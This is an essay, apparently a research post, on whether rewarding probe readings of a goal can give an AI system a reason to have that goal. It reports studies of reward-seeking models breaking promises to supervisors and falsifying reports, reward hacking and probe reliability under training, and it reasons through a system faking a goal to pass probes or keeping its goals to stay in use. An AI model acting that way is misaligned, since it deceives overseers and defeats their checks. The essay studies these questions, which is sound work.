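Sin and colleagues trained three models with a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs and tested them on three sets of tasks. The method raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points, while two standard methods that rewarded only the final answer lowered it by 1.0 and 5.1 points. Despite the method's name, the simulator verifies the belief that the evidence supports, and the reward ignores what the agent writes about its beliefs.

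After training, the agents acted on their written beliefs more often, but those beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. Even when the evidence was insufficient and they had themselves listed several possibilities, untrained agents gave an answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the tasks. Trained agents did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of turns.

The researchers also tried rewarding the written beliefs for matching the evidence. In one model, this raised the share of exactly correct lists from 39% to 57% on tasks like those in training. But accuracy on those tasks hardly changed, and on household robot tasks it fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. When they rewarded only the written beliefs, the model was no more accurate than before training. So the reward improved the agent's statements about its beliefs but not its decisions. Someone might conclude that an agent that writes "cups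 2 and 4" and then answers "cup 4" never believed what it wrote. If so, rewarding actions may be a better way to shape an agent's beliefs than rewarding its statements about them.

### The dispute over training on internal readings

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use readings of a system's internal states in training. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* presents the usual objection that a technique for reading a system eventually becomes less reliable if developers train the system to score well on it. Some experiments have found that this can happen. Critics are especially worried because developers may need the same techniques to check whether a finished system is safe, and a good reading is less reassuring if they trained the system to produce it.

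Defenders reply that every training signal, including ratings of behaviour, is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show which methods keep the readings reliable. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained Gemma as on the original. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, training changed the model's behaviour far more easily than its representations. In a small test reported in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) also found that probes could still largely detect toxicity in a model trained using probe scores. Other researchers think the risk may depend on whether training can change a system's goals without directly changing the beliefs that developers read.

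Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using techniques that need few resources in training and keeping different, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that techniques relying on the same assumptions might fail together.

The results so far are encouraging for hallucinations, but it is unclear how far they extend to goals. Prasad and colleagues could check their probes because a model with web search can usually find out whether a claim is true. Nobody has a comparable way to find out what an AI system ultimately wants, so developers can't work out how often a probe for a goal fires when the goal is absent. They would need that rate to calculate what their reward favours.

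## Whether such a reward can be a reason for the AI system

Suppose developers tell an AI system that they will keep it in use only if they read goal G in it. Let G be, for example, the goal of protecting users' privacy, and suppose the system doesn't have it yet. The offer resembles the demon's, except that the developers reward a reading of G rather than G itself, so anything that makes them read G in the system will earn the reward. The table gives four views of what the offer does for the system, and what must be true for each view to hold.

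| View | What the offer gives the system | What has to be true of the system |
|---|---|---|
| A training reward is only a cause | No reason, though training may still produce G | Its goals change through training, and what it knows about the reward plays no part |
| Scepticism about wrong-kind reasons | A reason to be read as having G, and perhaps to acquire G, but no reason for G itself | It believes the offer, and it has something to gain by staying in use |
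| Pragmatism | A reason for G itself, as well as reasons to act | Having G would bring a benefit and, if Raz's principle is true, the system can have G for the sake of that benefit |
| The system has no reasons | Nothing | It has no beliefs or goals that could be rational or irrational |

### Rewards that the system never considers

In reinforcement learning, a reward changes a system's parameters whether or not the system represents the reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) drew attention to this when many researchers expected very capable systems to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the system must want.

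Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to that behaviour, and that processing was probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out what the button does. It could then press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press the button again, but nothing in its training has made it care about that.

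Turner argues that training can select systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems that want reward, just as evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes without making this our main aim. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain place, and the only red object around is there. Training then selects just as strongly for robots that head for red objects as for robots that want reward.

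*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes training in similar terms. To estimate how strongly training favours a pattern of thought, you work out what the pattern would make the system do and how much those actions would help the system gain influence once it is in use. Developers who train on readings of G might therefore produce G in a system that never considers the reward, just as the people came to like a face without knowing that this made a circle larger. The reward would explain why the system has the goal, but it wouldn't be the system's reason for having it.

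This seems right about what happens when a training algorithm adjusts the parameters. But in the case of G, the developers also *tell* the system about the reward, and its beliefs about the reward could affect what it does. In work on natural agents, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two demands on reward: that it provide a signal for learning, and that it be what the agent tries to achieve. Turner denied that whatever provides the signal must also become the aim, but allowed that thoughts about reward could lead to rewarded behaviour and so grow stronger. Turner also acknowledged not having analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, so it may have these thoughts from the start.

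### Acting on a belief about what is rewarded

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether models act on such beliefs. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

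The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't simply tell a model what the grader rewards, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim, or may treat it as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

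The researchers made the two parties disagree because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured a certain programming style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its task. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

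| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had read about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to regulators. The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

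Nobody rewarded the models for what they did in these tests. The two copies behaved differently because of what they had read about rewards, so the rewards weren't working only in the way Turner described. This doesn't quite show that the late version broke its promise *for the reason* that the grader would reward it, since the documents might have created a cruder association between graders and finishing tasks. But the model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The researchers also checked their method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

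So there is fairly good evidence that some models treat a reward as a reason to *act*. Breaking a promise for a reward is like raising a hand for the demon's money, and sceptics and pragmatists agree that rewards are reasons for actions. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can adopt a goal because having that goal would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also don't try to distinguish models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A system that wanted to stay in use to pursue its present goals would want approval as a means.

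### Being read as having G, and having it

A sceptic about wrong-kind reasons can say that the offer may give such a system reasons to act, but not a reason for G itself. The system may have reason to write reasoning that a reviewer would take as a sign of G, to ask the developers for training that would give it G, or to alter its own parameters if it had access to them. But the reason to protect people's privacy is that leaks hurt them, and the offer has no bearing on that.

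Even the reason to acquire G may be weak, because the developers reward systems for testing positive for G, which a system can do without having it. Suppose 90% of systems that have G would test positive, as would 80% of systems that only act as though they have it. If staying in use is worth V to the system, having G is worth 0.9V − 0.8V = 0.1V more than pretending to have it. But the system might also lose something by its present standards if G still affected what it did when nobody was checking. If that loss were greater than 0.1V, the system would do better to pretend.

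All this assumes that staying in use is worth something to the system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation serves some goal, it may not serve a particular agent's goals. A system that cares only about finishing today's task may be indifferent to what happens tomorrow. One that wants users to have the best available help might prefer that the developers replace it with something better. If reasons depend on what an agent wants, the offer gives these systems no reason to do anything. Someone who thinks reasons depend on what is valuable would instead ask whether it would be good for the system to stay in use, whatever it wants.

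A pragmatist can agree that the offer is a reason to act, but say it is also a reason to have G. In an example from *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, your teammates would be disappointed if you didn't want to win tonight's game. That is a state-given reason to want to win, and the developers' offer would be a state-given reason to have G.

The pragmatist's view may eventually fit AI systems better than it fits people. A player who doesn't care about winning may try to care and fail, but a system that could retrain itself might give itself G quite reliably. Rinard could say that the system then had G *in order to* stay in use, while a sceptic would say that the offer was only a reason for the system to retrain itself.

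As with beliefs, it would help to see what happened if the developers withdrew the offer. But if the system stopped protecting privacy at once, it may have been protecting it only as a means of staying in use, in which case it never had G as a goal in its own right. The pragmatist's best example would be a system that cared about privacy for its own sake, but only as long as the developers rewarded it for caring.

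This is coherent. A hedonist might value friendship for its own sake because doing so is pleasant, and stop valuing it if it made them miserable. But nobody has yet shown that a language model can hold a goal this way. In Lindsey's test, the promise of a reward changed what Claude represented, but only by getting it to think about a word.

### Systems that may have no reasons

The sceptic and the pragmatist both assume that the system has beliefs and goals that can be rational or irrational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) examine this assumption for beliefs. They call something *arational*, rather than irrational, if standards of rationality don't apply to it. A toaster is arational, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that does apply to them.

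They argue that a language model trained only to predict text is arational, even if its internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective, but this kind of model's internal states only have to help it predict the next word, so a false picture of the world that improved its predictions would not be defective. These states therefore aren't beliefs. The training text is also full of contradictions, and it is hard to see why a model meant to capture it should be consistent.

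Further training can change the standard. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, and these ratings shape its internal states, then being true becomes part of what those states are supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues think that such a model may well have beliefs, and that these ought to be consistent. They propose measuring its credence in a claim by asking whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to answering yes and to answering no. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 going to evasive answers, the model's credence is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

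The measure assumes that the model doesn't lie, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. This limits its use in a case like G's, where the system has an incentive to give certain answers.

Their argument also gives some support to the view that a training reward is only a cause. Developers can change a model's belief by fine-tuning, but Hofweber and colleagues say this is "not a rational process for the model itself", because the change comes from outside. The new belief ought to be consistent with the model's other beliefs, but the model didn't adopt it in response to a reason. On this view, even a system with perfectly good beliefs and goals may have had no reason to acquire them.

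Hofweber and colleagues went further, doubting that the usual rules for revising beliefs applied to the models of the time, since it was unclear what a model's evidence would be. If this were true of the system in our case, the developers' announcement couldn't give it a reason to act, because the announcement wouldn't even be evidence of an offer. Their doubt now seems too pessimistic. AI agents look things up, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. The agents that searched for a red cylinder under four cups could use what they had seen to decide where to look next. This looks enough like responding to evidence that an announcement could presumably inform them too.

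Whether an AI system's goals can be rational or irrational is less clear, and Hofweber and colleagues leave that question for later. Their argument about belief suggests a further difficulty with rewarding probe readings. They think that truth can become the standard for an internal state because training selected the state for its contribution to truthfulness. By the same reasoning, if training selected a state for making a probe fire, then the state is supposed to make the probe fire. It might do this well without leading the system to protect anyone's privacy. Calling the state a goal of protecting privacy would then be a mistake, and the developers would have rewarded something else.

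### Judging a new goal by the present one

If a system does have goals, those goals may be its only standard for deciding whether to accept a new one. Suppose its present goal is for as many software bugs as possible to be found, no matter who finds them. If it accepts G, it will stay in use and find 60 bugs a day, because privacy will take up some of its effort. If it refuses, the developers will replace it with a system that finds 30 a day. Judged by its present goal, it should accept. If the replacement would find 80, it should refuse, even though the developers will then retire it.

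Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a machine that wants only to produce paperclips and is considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would normally keep the goal it has. This is the usual argument that advanced AI systems will protect their goals from change. But Häggström adds a case in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If refusing would end all paperclip production and obeying would allow some to continue, the machine would have a reason, by its own standard, to give up its goal of producing paperclips.

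In these examples, a system keeps or changes its goal depending on which would serve that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require a system to do even this. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to your ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing your ends for reasons). The argument that AI systems will protect their goals is supposed to rely only on means-rationality.

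Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down some cake. On Southan, Ward and Semler's view, she has not been means-irrational. Eating the cake is no longer her goal when she turns it down, so she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

A critic whom Southan answered in an online discussion gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. This will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means to your goal. They make an exception when the means is continuing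 to have the goal, because someone who abandons a goal never fails to achieve it while they still have it.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. On the first day she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still wants it later. Throwing away her brushes would be irrational, and losing the goal has the same effect on the wall. Southan, Ward and Semler would have a better case with goals that we want to achieve only if we still have them. Many people, for example, want to finish a novel only if they keep enjoying it, and they are not irrational if they lose interest.

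The disagreement is also limited, because Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes you more likely to achieve it, and doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. A system could have this bias even if changing its goals weren't always irrational.

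The system's present goals can therefore favour accepting or refusing G, depending on what would happen next. But these considerations all concern the effects of having G. The number of bugs the system would find has no bearing on whether privacy is worth protecting. So a reason to refuse G for the sake of an old goal is of the wrong kind, just as the developers' offer is. A sceptic would call it a reason to prevent the change, not a reason against G itself.

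### Rewarding a goal and arguing for it

Developers could instead tell the system why privacy matters. People tell AI systems about their illnesses and debts, and they can lose jobs or marriages if others find out. These facts are object-given reasons for G. They would count in favour of protecting privacy even if the developers didn't care what goals the system had.

Anthropic tries to give reasons of this sort in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution explains much of the thinking behind its values instead of only laying down rules, and Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to endorse these values as its own. But Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution, and it acknowledges that this training shapes Claude's endorsement, which is therefore not strong evidence that the values are right.

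So explaining a goal is not always an alternative to training. If Hofweber and colleagues are right about fine-tuning, a model could acquire a goal from a document that gives excellent reasons for it, without adopting it for those reasons. What the model learned might still be useful. If it had learned why privacy matters, it could work out what to do in unfamiliar cases, such as when a doctor urgently needs an unconscious patient's records. A system that had only learned to produce signs of G would have no similar guide unless it knew what the developers would look for.

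Rewards may also affect which reasons a system acts on. Some researchers claim that when developers reward an output, they reinforce both the behaviour and the motive behind it. If so, two systems rewarded for the same behaviour could end up with different goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once a system is in use, depending on what motivated it. It adds that the behavioural selection model leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motives.

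*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* provides some evidence for the claim about motives. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers reinforced only honest solutions, but training on reasoning about hacks still made a model hack more. They suggest that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. The result doesn't settle whether the training reinforced a motive, because a model's written reasoning is also part of its output. The model may have learned to write about hacks more often, which may have made it more likely to try them.

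More evidence comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that it is allowed to exploit flaws in the tests. Højmark and colleagues report that teaching a model to reward hack can make it behave badly in other situations, and that inoculation prompting partly prevents this. The prompt seems to matter because it changes how the model understands what it is doing. Exploiting a flaw with permission isn't cheating, so rewarding it needn't encourage a willingness to cheat.

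This is a problem for developers who make an offer like the one about G. If a system protects privacy during training because it expects the developers to keep it in use in return, rewarding it may strengthen its interest in being kept in use. Højmark and colleagues similarly worry that training a reward-seeking model to behave better might change only its beliefs about what earns a reward. A model that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward can score as well as one that does what its developers intend, so training cannot penalise the first model's strategy.

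Højmark and colleagues' method might help tell such systems apart. Researchers could train some copies of a system on documents that disagree about whether developers reward protecting privacy, and others on documents that disagree about whether leaks harm people. If only the documents about rewards changed how the copies handled private information, the system would probably be protecting privacy for the sake of the reward. If only the documents about harm did, the system would seem to be responding to what makes privacy worth protecting.
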